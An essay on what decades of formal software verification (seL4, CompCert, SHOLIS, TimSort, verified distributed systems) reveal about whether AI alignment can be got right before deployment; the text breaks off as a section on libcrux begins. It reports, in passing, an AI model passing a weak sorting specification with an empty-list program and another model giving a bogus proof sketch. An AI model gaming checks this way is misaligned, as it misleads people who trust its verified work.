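# What the history of verified software says about getting AI alignment right before deployment

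## What a software proof covers, and why the alignment debate cites it

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or design satisfies a written specification, usually with a computer checking each step. Engineers have applied it to compilers, operating-system kernels, file systems and cryptographic code, mostly where an error would be expensive or dangerous. Only a tiny fraction of software is formally verified, according to *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), because proving a program correct has taken far more human labor than writing one.

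The history of the field also bears on a dispute about AI alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Some people think developers must solve alignment before they deploy a dangerous system, while others think they can solve it only through repeated trial and correction. Formal verification is software engineering's main attempt to make a program right before anyone relies on it, and after several decades there is a fair amount of evidence about which errors it removes and which it misses.

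### Specification, program and proof

A specification states precisely what a system must do and lists the assumptions about its surroundings. A proof shows that every run of the system's code that starts under those assumptions gives a result the specification allows.

The usual notation goes back to *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), in which the British computer scientist Tony Hoare set out rules for reasoning about program text. In its modern form, {P} S {Q} means that if condition P holds before program S starts, condition Q holds when S finishes. Hoare's example was a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q equal to 0. As long as y is no larger than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. For 17 divided by 5, (r, q) runs through (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3).

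The proof rests on one equation, x = r + y·q. It holds at the start, because x = x + y·0. Each pass through the loop preserves it, because (r − y) + y·(1 + q) equals r + y·q. When the loop stops, r is smaller than y, so r and q are the remainder and quotient. The argument doesn't depend on the numbers 17 and 5, so a few lines of algebra cover infinitely many inputs, which testing examples could not do.

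Hoare's theorem also doesn't guarantee that the program finishes. If y is 0, the loop never ends, since subtracting 0 changes nothing. The theorem is still true, because it describes only the results of runs that finish. Hoare knew this, and called the theorem a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness.

People make mistakes in long proofs, so most modern work uses a proof assistant, a program in which an engineer writes the specification, the code and the proof together. *QED at Large*, a survey by Ringer, Sergey and colleagues (2020), describes the usual design, in which elaborate tools may help find the proof, but a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof against basic rules of logic. One group built a checker of fewer than 2,700 lines. With such a checker, it doesn't matter who found the proof. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas,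 Rust, and Lean* (2026), AI agents did most of the proof work, and the team did not have to trust their output.

### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Suppose a programmer needs a routine that puts a list of numbers in order. Hillel Wayne's *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* defines "in order" exactly: whenever position i comes before position j in the list, the number at i is no larger than the number at j. Suppose the specification requires only this of the output.

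A routine that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two positions that could break the rule. The proof takes a line or two, and a proof checker correctly accepts it. A routine that always returned 1, 2, 3 would pass as well.

The repair is a second condition: the output contains the same elements as the input. Given the list 3, 1, 3, an empty output now fails. Even this wording needs care. If "the same elements" means only that every number in one list appears somewhere in the other, then 1, 3 passes and a duplicate has vanished. The condition has to be that each number occurs equally often in both lists. With that, exactly one output is right for each input. (Speed is still open. A routine that tries every possible arrangement until it hits a sorted one also qualifies, and 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements.)

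Slips like this happen in practice. Bursuc and colleagues gave AI language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for a program and a proof for each. One task was to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification's key clause was circular, requiring that a number belong to the result exactly when it belongs to the input and occurs once in the result. An empty result satisfies this clause because no number belongs to it or occurs in it once. A model wrote a program that returns an empty list, with a short proof, and the checker passed it. The same file contained an ordinary test with the expected answer 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123, which an empty list fails.

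The team inspected a random sample of successful solutions by hand, five for each language and data source, and judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. Those rates come from small exercises, many of which a language model had translated from one formal language to another, so they are probably a poor guide to the quality of a kernel specification that experts refined for years.

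### Five places an error can lie

When verified software does the wrong thing, the error can lie in any of five places.

| Where the error lies | What it looks like for the sorting routine | Does a proof rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation bug: the code departs from its specification | The routine drops the last number of a long list | Yes |
| Specification gap: the specification omits or misstates a need | The specification demands ascending order and nothing else | No |
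| False assumption about the environment | The proof assumes that nothing else changes the list during sorting, and another program does | No |
| Code outside the proof | Unverified code that reads the list from disk skips a line | No |
| Faulty proof tools | The proof checker accepts an invalid step | No |

A proof rules out implementation bugs in the code it covers, provided that its assumptions hold and its tools work. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the verified operating-system kernel seL4, explains its result to outsiders in *The Proof*. The group warns there that a proof establishes exactly what its authors stated, which may differ from what they meant.

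A proof's trusted computing base is everything the proof takes for granted. The term came from computer security in 1981, and "trusted" here means that the result depends on a component, whether or not anyone has good reason to rely on it. The base includes the specification, the proof checker, the hardware and any unverified compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions). All the rows marked "No" in the table are errors in the trusted computing base.

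*Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) reports a proof about the code that runs an Ethernet device. The proof assumes that the device behaves as its mathematical model describes, that neighboring parts of the operating system follow an agreed protocol for passing data, and that the kernel underneath does not malfunction. It also relies on an unverified translator, which turns the annotated driver code into statements for an automatic prover to check. If the translator makes a mistake, the prover could correctly confirm a statement even though the corresponding claim about the driver is false.

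Engineers can shrink the trusted computing base by extending the proof. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), a team working with AI agents verified xv6, a small operating-system kernel, as the finished binary file that the processor runs. That removed the compiler, the linker and the rest of the build process from the base, leaving chiefly a formal model of the RISC-V processor and the software that checks the proof. The team fixed a bug in how the processor model updated the marks that show whether a program has read or written a page of memory. It also ran conformance tests on the model, but noted that they do not cover every case. Trustworthy Systems holds that a proof always rests on some assumptions about the physical world, which people have to check by other means.

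### Proof and testing

A tester runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra held that this can reveal bugs but never show that none are left. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra himself allowed exceptions. If a function has finitely many inputs, trying all of them proves it correct. That takes four runs for a function of two yes-or-no values, but for lists of ten 32-bit numbers it takes 2³²⁰ runs, about 10⁹⁶, which is far too many to be practical.

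Testing has its own advantage, which matters for nearly all the evidence about verified software. A test runs the compiled program on real hardware, so it can expose an error in any of the five places. It also compares the result with a person's expectation, which may be right where the specification is wrong, as with the deduplicated list above. Forty years after his first article on the subject, Hoare wrote in *Retrospective* (2009) that his basic mistake had been to set proof up in opposition to testing. He had come to see them as mutually supporting ways of gathering evidence, and he added that verification cannot protect against errors in the specification itself.

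### From proofs on paper to verified systems

*Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) describes a talk on program correctness that Alan Turing gave at a conference in Cambridge in 1949. He took a routine that computes factorials by repeated addition and attached assertions to points in its flowchart, so that a person could check them one by one. To show that the routine ends, he also asked for a quantity that keeps falling until the machine stops. The talk remained obscure, and systematic methods came only in the late 1960s. In 1966 Peter Naur argued for the correctness of a program that finds the largest number in an array, though without formal rules. Robert Floyd supplied rules for flowcharts in 1967, and Hoare extended them to ordinary program text two years later. In 1971 Foley and Hoare proved the sorting program Quicksort correct. Their specification required the program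 to leave elements outside the sorted segment unchanged, which a requirement for ascending order alone would not have covered.

These proofs were written on paper and could be poor. Wayne cites an essay on how much of the period's supposedly proven code would have crashed as soon as anyone ran it. Computer checking began around 1970 with Automath, which verified individual steps of mathematical arguments. In 1972 Robin Milner's Stanford LCF let a user direct the proof while the machine filled in routine steps. Several of today's proof assistants descend from LCF, including Isabelle and Coq (now called Rocq).

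Industry was slow to follow. When Hoare moved to a university in 1968, he expected that his research would find no wide industrial use before he retired, and it had found none when he retired in 1999. Hackers eventually persuaded software managers of its value by exploiting errors that no reasonable test would have reached. For years Hoare had supposed that a fatal accident would persuade them. By then proof software had improved enormously, thanks to faster computers and to algorithms that he estimated were at least a thousand times more efficient.

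Large verified systems include the C compiler CompCert, which appeared in 2006, and seL4, whose proof appeared in 2009. Verified file systems and distributed systems followed. By 2019, Ringer and colleagues report, Google's Chrome browser included cryptographic code that its developers had verified in Coq.

### The two positions on alignment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, argues that developers must solve alignment before they run a system so powerful that nobody could undo its failure. He calls the first run of such a system the "first critical try". If alignment fails then, people cannot learn from the error and try again.

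The opposing view is that complex technology becomes safe through use. Its supporters favor iterative deployment, in which developers release systems in steps, learn from the failures at each step and fix them before the next. They argue that people who try to settle everything in advance will prepare for the wrong problems, because only working systems reveal the real ones.

Verified software is a fair place to look for evidence because no other part of software engineering has tried as hard to be right in advance. The field had this ambition from the start. Hoare listed a lost spacecraft and a world war among the possible consequences of programming errors. Verification teams also write down their assumptions, so when a verified system fails, an investigator can usually tell which of the five places the error was in. When the error was found matters just as much as where. A specification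 gap that engineers notice while writing the proof harms nobody and supports the case for work done in advance, while a gap found only after release weakens that case.

The sample is favorable, though. Wayne observes that many recent successes involve software whose purpose is easy to express in mathematics. A compiler's specification, for example, is nearly complete once it says that the compiler must never change a program's meaning. He contrasts this with software that must tell pictures of parks from pictures of birds, for which people can supply plenty of examples but no definition. What developers want from an AI system seems similarly hard to define.

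Someone can want alignment solved before deployment without demanding a formal proof of it. A developer might instead rely on a well-tested theory of how AI systems learn, or on experiments with weaker systems. Gaps in software proofs therefore do not refute Yudkowsky's position, and a flawless kernel would not show that anyone can specify what an AI should want.

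## Bugs that were found while proving software correct

A team's first attempt to prove a program correct usually fails. When a step of the proof fails, the team has to work out whether the program is wrong, the specification is wrong, or the argument lacks a fact it needs. Several teams counted the errors they found this way.

### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, a pared-down version of the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware. A bug there can undermine everything else on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe how they wrote it in 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and how they described its behavior at three levels of detail.

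The abstract specification, at the top, gives the effect of every operation a program can request from the kernel but leaves the method open. For example, when the kernel chooses which thread of a program runs next, the abstract specification permits any ready thread or the idle thread. The executable specification specifies the method, which is to go through the queues from highest priority to lowest and let threads of equal priority take turns. The team wrote this layer as a working prototype in the language Haskell and translated it automatically into the proof assistant Isabelle. The C code at the bottom does the same job with pointers and arrays, and the programmers wrote it by hand so they could tune it for speed.

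Two refinement proofs connect the layers. A refinement proof shows that an abstract description allows everything a more detailed program can do. The team first defined a relation R that pairs abstract states with the concrete states that represent them. For example, the kernel's record of which access rights derive from which others is a tree in the abstract specification and a linked list in the executable one, and R pairs each tree with the lists that encode it. The team then had to show that whenever R pairs an abstract state σ with a concrete state s, and the concrete program can step from s to s′, the abstract description permits a step from σ to some σ′ that R pairs with s′. If this holds for every step, no run of the concrete program, however long, can leave the behavior that the abstract description allows. One proof showed that the executable specification refines the abstract one,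 and the other that the C code refines the executable specification. Refinement carries over from layer to layer, so together they show that the C code refines the abstract specification.

Most steps of the proof are valid only if the kernel's data are consistent beforehand. The team therefore also proved more than 150 invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every kernel operation. One is that every reference the kernel might follow leads to an object of the expected type.

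While working on the upper proof, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. Roughly half had to do with bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier. In some places the kernel failed to check input from a user's program. In others, a side effect halfway through an operation broke an invariant, or the designers had assumed more than was true at that point. Typos were common too, even though the team had already tested the executable specification fairly well.

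By the time the C proof started, students using the kernel in several internal projects and developers adapting it to a second type of processor had found 16 defects. The C proof uncovered another 144. These were all shallow, because the programmers had worked from a precise specification that the team had already verified. They had made typos, misread the specification, or forgotten to update code after the specification changed. For example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF (255) when no interrupt is active. Most of the code tested for that value, but one check compared it with NULL, which is 0, so it would have treated "no interrupt" as a real interrupt. Many of these simple errors could still have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

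It's tempting to read 144 against 16 as a score for proof against testing, but the people who found the 16 were using the kernel for other purposes and not running a full test campaign. The C code was also fresh, since the programmers had finished the first version in three weeks. The proof covered 7,500 lines of it, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, which comes to one defect for every 50 lines or so. Ordinary tests would surely have caught some of these, though nobody knows how many. (Klein and colleagues are less confident in testing than this suggests. They infer from the typos in the executable specification that tests may miss more obvious faults than people expect.)

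The changes to the specification matter more for getting things right in advance. The team kept correcting the specification as it worked, including during the C proof, which led to 78 further changes to the two specifications. Of these, 44 made the proof easier, and 34 added limits of the implementation that users needed to know about, such as the maximum size of certain identifiers. So in trying to prove the kernel correct, the team also debugged the specification, well before anyone depended on it.

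Proof exposes a bug only where two descriptions disagree or one of them breaks an invariant that the team thought to state. Klein and colleagues concede that a gap in the specification goes unnoticed if the code shares it. They respond that the abstract specification is a third the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts, so people can examine it more easily. The group later proved further properties, including that the kernel enforces access rights correctly. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) argue in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that such proofs narrow the gap between the specification and what people want from the kernel.

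### Cedar: proofs about a model, tests on the code

Amazon's Cedar is a language for access rules, such as a rule that interns may not create new task lists. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developers wrote a 1,700-line model of it in the proof assistant Lean and proved properties of the model. They wrote the production code separately, in about 15,700 lines of Rust, and proved nothing about it.

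They checked the Rust code against the model by fuzzing, which means testing a program with very large numbers of automatically generated inputs. In differential testing, a tool feeds the same random input to the model and the Rust code and reports any difference in their outputs. Some components, such as the parser that reads in the rules, had no model, so the tool checked general properties instead, for instance that printing a rule and reading it back gives the same rule. Each test target ran for six hours a day, usually on millions of inputs.

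The developers found 4 bugs through proof and 21 through testing. All four were in the validator, which checks in advance that a rule can't cause a type error, such as a numeric comparison between two users. Lean accepts a recursive function only if someone can show that it always finishes. While trying to show this for the validator, the developers discovered that it could run forever on certain inputs. Their random tests had missed this bug because the inputs that trigger it are extremely rare. They found the other three bugs while trying to prove that no rule the validator accepts ever causes a type error.

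Of the 21 bugs from testing, 10 were disagreements between the model and the Rust code, 8 were in the parser and the formatter, and 3 involved rules that caused type errors after the validator had accepted them. The model was not always correct. In one case it rejected "::" in internet addresses where the Rust code correctly accepted it. In another, the model and the code measured text length in different units. Neither was clearly wrong, and the team dropped the feature because it confused users more than it helped them.

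The split of 21 to 4 is weak evidence of which method is better. The testers had about ten times as much code to search, including a parser and a formatter that nobody had tried to prove anything about. They also found their three validator bugs before the proof about the validator was complete, so on a different schedule the provers might have found those first. Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that testing missed. One was a mistake in how the Rust code decides whether a user belongs to a group. No generated input triggered it, and a proof about the Lean model could not have exposed it.

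### SHOLIS: faults by stage

The Ship Helicopter Operating Limits Information System (SHOLIS) warns a naval ship's crew when conditions are unsafe for a helicopter to take off or land. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) records about 330 faults in the system's development and the stage at which the team found each one.

The software company Praxis Critical Systems wrote a specification of about 300 pages, partly in the mathematical notation Z. Two engineers then wrote about 150 proofs about the Z text, mostly by hand. A typical proof showed that an operation has a possible result in every situation where it may run. Later the team proved that the safety-critical code matched the specification, and that no part of the code could fail through an error such as division by zero. The table lists the main checking stages, with figures from *The Value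 of Verification* (King and colleagues, 1999), an earlier report that counted faults slightly more broadly. The team found most of the remaining faults while designing and writing the software.

| Stage | Share of all faults found | Share of project effort |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the Z specification | 16% | 2.5% |
| Unit tests (of single components) | 16% | 25% |
| Integration tests | 1% | 1% |
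| Proofs about the code | 5.5% | 4% |
| System validation tests | 21.5% | 9.5% |
| Acceptance tests | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The whole project took 19 person-years, so the Z proofs took about half a person-year. For the same effort, they found ten times as many faults as the unit tests, partly because they came first, when there was most to find. The code proofs came after much of the unit testing. King and colleagues looked at a sample of the faults from unit testing and concluded that the code proofs would have caught them too if they had been done earlier.

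They also report a fairer comparison. While the two engineers wrote their Z proofs, an independent team spent a similar amount of effort writing test cases from the same specification. Both the developers and the independent team had already formally reviewed the text. The provers found 50 faults in it and the test writers found 4. This is good evidence that proving things about a specification is a much more effective way to find faults in it than writing test cases, though it doesn't compare proof with running tests, since nobody could run them yet.

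King and colleagues classified 32 of the faults. Eleven were contradictions, such as two overlapping cases that required different results, 7 were missing cases, and 4 were failures to record something the system had to remember. In the other 10, the specification required the wrong behavior or left some value undetermined, but the proof itself was correct. The engineers noticed these 10 only because they had to understand the text closely to write the proofs. An automatic prover would presumably have accepted all 10, which is a reason for some caution now that AI agents write many proofs.

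The proofs missed many faults. Before delivery, the team ran the complete system in validation tests and found more than a fifth of all faults. Many of these were gaps in the specification that 500 pages of proof had not revealed, and they came from the original requirements or from mistakes in translating them into Z. Unit tests also exposed faults in two small but critical calculations, which the proofs had missed because the proof tools could not reason precisely about rounding. The code proofs did reveal one serious bug that the tests up to then had missed, a path through the program that broke a safety invariant. Once a developer understood it, he could put the test installation into an invalid state by pressing a few buttons.

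### TimSort

All the software discussed so far was new, but TimSort was already the standard sorting method in Java, Python and Android when de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues tried to verify the Java version (*Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*, 2017).

TimSort looks for stretches of a list that are already in order, called runs, and merges them. It records the lengths of the runs waiting to be merged, under the rule that each length is greater than the next one and greater than the next two together. When a new run arrives, a routine merges runs until the rule holds again, but it checks only the last three lengths. Suppose the lengths are 120, 80, 25 and 20, and a run of 30 arrives. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, the routine merges the 25 and the 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30. The last three now satisfy the rule, because 80 is greater than 75 and 45 is greater than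 30, so the routine stops. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, so the rule is still broken, and the program doesn't detect it.

The error matters because of how much memory Java sets aside. Under the rule, the lengths grow so fast from right to left that 40 places are enough for any list Java can hold. When the rule is broken, the lengths can grow more slowly, so more of them fit into the same list. The team constructed a list of 67,108,864 elements that needs 41 places, and Java crashed on it. On Android, which had missed an earlier partial fix, 65,536 elements were enough. Only a list with a very particular structure causes the crash, which helps explain why years of heavy use had not exposed the error.

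The maintainers of the Python and Android versions, among others, fixed the rule. Java's maintainers only allocated more memory, and de Gouw and colleagues pointed out that nobody had a machine-checked proof that this was enough. A year later, *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (Auger, Jugé and colleagues, 2018) reported a bug in the Java version that could still make sorting fail.

De Gouw and colleagues proved that their repaired routine always finishes and never crashes. They did not prove that its output is in order, so a routine that left the list untouched would also satisfy their top-level specification.

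### Amazon's TLA+ models

Other teams check the design and leave the code to testing. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) reports that Amazon's engineers had done this for critical systems since 2011. They write the design in TLA+, a specification language, and run a model checker, which goes through every state that a small version of the design can reach.

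An early case was the database service DynamoDB. Tim Rath, who designed its methods for copying data and surviving failures, had tested them extensively and written detailed informal proofs, according to an abridged version of the Amazon paper. Model checking still found three bugs. According to slides from Amazon Web Services (2024), exposing them took sequences of up to 35 steps, far more than a person can reliably think through when several computers may fail at any point. Earlier slides from Amazon Web Services (2023) show that Amazon's code repositories held more than 100 TLA+ models by that year.

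Model checking takes less work than a full proof but gives a weaker guarantee. It covers only systems of the sizes the engineers tried, and it doesn't show whether the programmers implemented the design faithfully.

### Bugs that an AI reviewer missed

Category Labs, which develops the blockchain Monad, published a comparison of proof and review by AI models in 2026. Monad accepts transactions based on account balances that are a few blocks old, so its designers reserve 10 units of currency in each account for fees. The company wanted to prove that every accepted transaction can pay its fee when it runs, because the chain halts if one can't.

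In July 2025, an engineer modeled the written design in the proof assistant Rocq, before anyone had programmed it, and found that it checked only the balance of the account sending a transaction. If Alice had delegated control of her account to a program, a transaction from Bob could empty it, leaving her unable to pay for her next transaction, which the network had already accepted. In June 2026, the company gave the same document to Claude Opus 4.8, a frontier model at the time. The model missed this bug but found a different, perhaps subtler one that human reviewers had also caught. When the company asked it to look for undefined behavior in a C++ file, meaning operations for which the language standard guarantees no result, it missed a bug that the company had found while proving the code correct.

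One bug got past both the AI model and the proof. The proof covered only a model of the balance check, and the programmers wrote the real check afterwards. Meanwhile, colleagues had changed how the system reads balances when it runs transactions in parallel, and the new check did not account for this. It accepted a transaction that could not pay its fee, and a computer on the test network crashed. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly reviewed the code without finding the bug. When the company gave it a formal specification of the check, it first produced a bogus proof sketch, then found the bug as soon as someone asked for a counterexample. In this case, stating the property exactly helped find the bug without a finished proof.

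Category Labs warns that these trials are too few for firm conclusions. The results may also become outdated quickly. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 missed one design bug in a plain review and found it only while attempting a proof. Three months later, Opus 4.8 found the same bug by plain review, although the company can't rule out that earlier discussions of the bug were in the training data.

### How far to trust these counts

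Nearly all of these figures come from people with a stake in the result. Klein's team built the kernel it verified. Three of the four SHOLIS authors worked for Praxis, which also owned the proof tools for the code, and Category Labs uses its account to recruit proof engineers. Teams that abandoned a proof have less reason to publish bug counts, so the published record probably makes the method look better than it is. The units also differ. The seL4 team counted changes for its specifications but defects for its code, so nobody can add the two or compare them with the faults in SHOLIS. King and colleagues also did not manage a serious analysis of how severe the faults they found were.

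Individual bugs are much better evidence than the totals. Anyone can work through the TimSort example on paper without having to trust the people who found the bug. A few such cases are enough to show that proof work exposes real errors that competent reviewers and testers missed, and that some of these errors are in the specification.

These counts don't show how many bugs remained. A standard way to estimate that number, which Category Labs explains with the example of counting frogs in a pond, is to have two groups search independently and see how many of their finds coincide. If testers find 20 bugs and provers find 30, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 30 / 10 = 60. The two groups have found 40 different bugs between them, so about 20 are left. This works only if both groups search the same version of the program. The seL4 developers sensibly fixed bugs as they found them,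 so the early users' 16 defects and the provers' 144 could not overlap, and the figures can't be used to estimate how many bugs were left when the proof was done.

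## What testers found in software already proved correct

The most direct way to find what a proof missed is to try to break the finished system. Researchers have done this to a C compiler, three distributed systems, several cryptographic libraries and a compression program, all at least partly verified and nearly all built by other people. They found bugs every time, but hardly any were in code that a proof covered.

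### Random programs against C compilers

When testers run a compiler on random programs, they don't know what each program should print. They can still find bugs through differential testing, which Cedar's developers used to check their code against a model. Compiler testers use other compilers in place of the model. If one compiler's version of a program prints 0 and the others print 1, at least one compiler is wrong, most likely the one in the minority.

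*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates C programs for testing compilers. Each generated program does some computation and prints a checksum of its global variables. The hard part was making sure that every program has only one correct output. The C standard lists 191 kinds of operation, such as overflowing a signed integer, that leave a program with no defined meaning, and 52 cases where the compiler may choose between behaviors. A program containing one of the 191 is allowed to print anything, so if two compilers gave different results for it, that would not show a bug in either. Csmith avoids these cases partly by how it builds the code and partly by adding checks, for instance around arithmetic that might overflow.

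Voting fails if most compilers make the same mistake. The team never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, though it would have missed a case where all of them did.

Over three years, the team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. For example, the GCC version that came with one release of Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a comparison of 1 and 255 so that 1 came out larger. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, meaning those bugs block a release until someone fixes them.

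CompCert was one of the 11. Its developers had proved that its middle stages, which optimize the program, preserve the program's meaning, but they had no proof for part of the front end, which interprets the C text. The team found six bugs in that unproved part that produced wrong code. One bug appeared in a program that tested whether −1 is at most "1 && x", which is always 0 or 1. The comparison is true, but CompCert's code evaluated it as false, apparently because it treated the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into a huge positive number.

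Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has room for a 16-bit number, which can't go below −32,768. The description omitted this limit, and CompCert generated the instruction with −44,432. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected it, so no wrong program came out. The proof was sound, but it was about a processor slightly different from the real one.

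The team found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler but none in those of CompCert, after about six CPU-years of testing (the work one processor does in six years). By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could no longer find bugs that produced wrong code. Meanwhile, CompCert's main developer had extended the proof to cover the number conversions that caused trouble in the front end.

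This is strong evidence, with some limits. Csmith's test programs used no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamic memory. CompCert is also much smaller than GCC or LLVM and has fewer optimizations to get wrong.

The same study shows how far testing and repair can go without proof. Yang and colleagues compiled a million random programs with ten versions of LLVM. Version 1.9 miscompiled about 0.2% of them, and version 2.4 miscompiled as many as 7.5%. In version 2.8, after LLVM's developers had fixed many of the reported bugs, the rate was about two in a million. That is close to CompCert's rate of zero, but it was measured on the kind of program that had guided the repairs, so the rate on other programs could be higher.

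Later work on CompCert agrees with the first results. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) mentions a second technique, which alters parts of a program that a given input never reaches and checks that the output stays the same. This technique also exposed no bugs in the verified parts. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviews the bugs found in CompCert's releases and traces all of them to the specification or to unverified components. It mainly recommends checking the formal description of each processor against the real one.

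### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers and has to keep working when some of them crash or the network loses messages. The rules that keep the computers in agreement, called the protocol, are hard to program correctly. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems whose protocols had machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi each keep identical copies of a service on several servers, and Chapar is a simple database. All three were research prototypes, with 20,000 to 54,000 lines of code each.

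The team read the code, wrote test cases and tried out bugs known from other systems. They also built a fuzzer that duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and faked errors from the operating system. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
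| Protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The paper mentions four tool bugs in one sentence but describes only three, and the total of 16 also requires three.) The zeros in the last row mean that the team found no protocol bugs in more than eight months of work, although it looked specifically for them.

The shim layer is the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network, disk or operating system. Nine of the 11 shim bugs could crash or hang a server. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three systems and no shim bugs.

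One of Chapar's bugs shows how a correct proof and a broken system can go together. Chapar is supposed to guarantee that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause. The team broke this guarantee as follows:

1. Client A sets an entry called "key" to "NA" and then to "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and responds by setting "key-effect" to "Reply".
3. The network delivers the packet with A's first update a second time, and the server changes "key" back to "NA".
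4. Client C reads "Reply", looks for the request behind it, and gets "NA".

Before a Chapar server applies an update, it checks that it has already applied everything the update depends on. If an old update arrives again, it always passes this check, because the server applied its dependencies long ago. The algorithm's inventors had assumed a reliable network, where the check is enough. But Chapar's servers communicated through UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or repeat packets, so a server could apply an old update again. Chapar's developers correctly replied that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as their model describes, and suggested that one possible fix was to stop using UDP.

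One bug in the shim group occurred while verified code was running. If a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server had to list the requests the first had missed. The function that built this list was generated from verified code, but it called itself once for every entry and ran out of memory. It was building the list correctly, but the proof didn't cover how much memory it needed.

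IronFleet's specification did not require the service to detect duplicate requests, although its code did. Clients resend a request when they get no answer, so the same request can arrive twice, and a bank that failed to detect the copy might credit a single deposit twice. Fonseca and colleagues switched this feature off by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed a single operation on a counter to leave it at any value.

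IronFleet's developers said they had known about this and did not consider it a bug, because they thought an application could filter out duplicates itself. They added a comment to the code explaining this. The servers were working correctly, so the disagreement is about what the proof should have guaranteed. Still, the verifier would not have warned a programmer who later broke the duplicate filter by accident.

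The team turned the idea behind the seven-line change into an automated test of specifications. Their tool disables random pieces of code and reruns the verification. If the proof still passes, the specification doesn't require whatever the disabled code did. For three functions in IronFleet, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find changes that switched off the duplicate filter and still passed verification.

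The worst tool bug was in NuBuild, the program that runs IronFleet's verification. NuBuild calls the verifier Dafny on each file and reads its output. Dafny printed a summary with the number of errors, followed by a second message if its underlying automatic prover had crashed. The summary counted only errors the prover had found, so after a crash it reported zero. NuBuild stopped reading after the summary, so it then passed any program, even one that asserted "false".

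The team noticed because the prover that came with IronFleet could not start, as its package combined a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. Even where the prover did start, the same thing could have happened whenever memory ran out. None of the tool bugs was in the part that reasons about proofs.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues collected one year of bug reports for four widely used distributed systems without proofs: LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. They left out low-severity reports and counted 555 bugs, though their printed categories add up to 549. Twelve, about 2%, were protocol bugs, and each system had at least one. Far more were in the code that stores data on each machine (230) and in management tools (160).

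The team warns against comparing the totals. The four systems had many more features and users than the prototypes, and the researchers counted existing bug reports for them instead of searching for new bugs. The protocol figures are more informative, and suggest that verification removed a kind of error that experienced teams still make after decades of research on these protocols. But protocol errors made up only 2% of the reports, and most of the rest concerned features that no verified system in the study had. Protocol bugs may do more damage than the average bug in a management tool, but the count doesn't measure that.

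### Why two errors have to coincide

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy. In ordinary software, one mistake in the code is enough to cause a failure. A verified component can violate a verified property only if the code is wrong and the specification or verifier has an error that hides that particular mistake. IronFleet's gap could have hidden a broken duplicate filter, but most other mistakes in the protocol would still have made the proof fail.

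Suppose programmers leave 20 serious errors in a component, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of falling into a gap in the specification. On average, only 0.2 errors would remain after the proof. These numbers are invented, but they show why a proof can still eliminate nearly all the errors when its specification has a few gaps.

The calculation is optimistic because it treats the two kinds of error as unrelated. Often the same people write the code and the specification, so a requirement they forget in one is likely to be missing from the other. Yang and colleagues mention an experiment in which Knight and Leveson found a substantial number of shared errors among programs that different people had written separately to the same requirements. Csmith, however, exposed no shared errors among unrelated compilers.

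Redundancy also protects only the verified part. In Chapar, the wrong assumption about the network was enough by itself.

### A library whose proofs nobody ran

The second check only helps if someone runs it. This was at issue in a public dispute in 2026 over libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. In February, Nadim Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software reported several vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries. Its first post, *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), contrasted them with Cryspen's promise of "the highest level of assurance".

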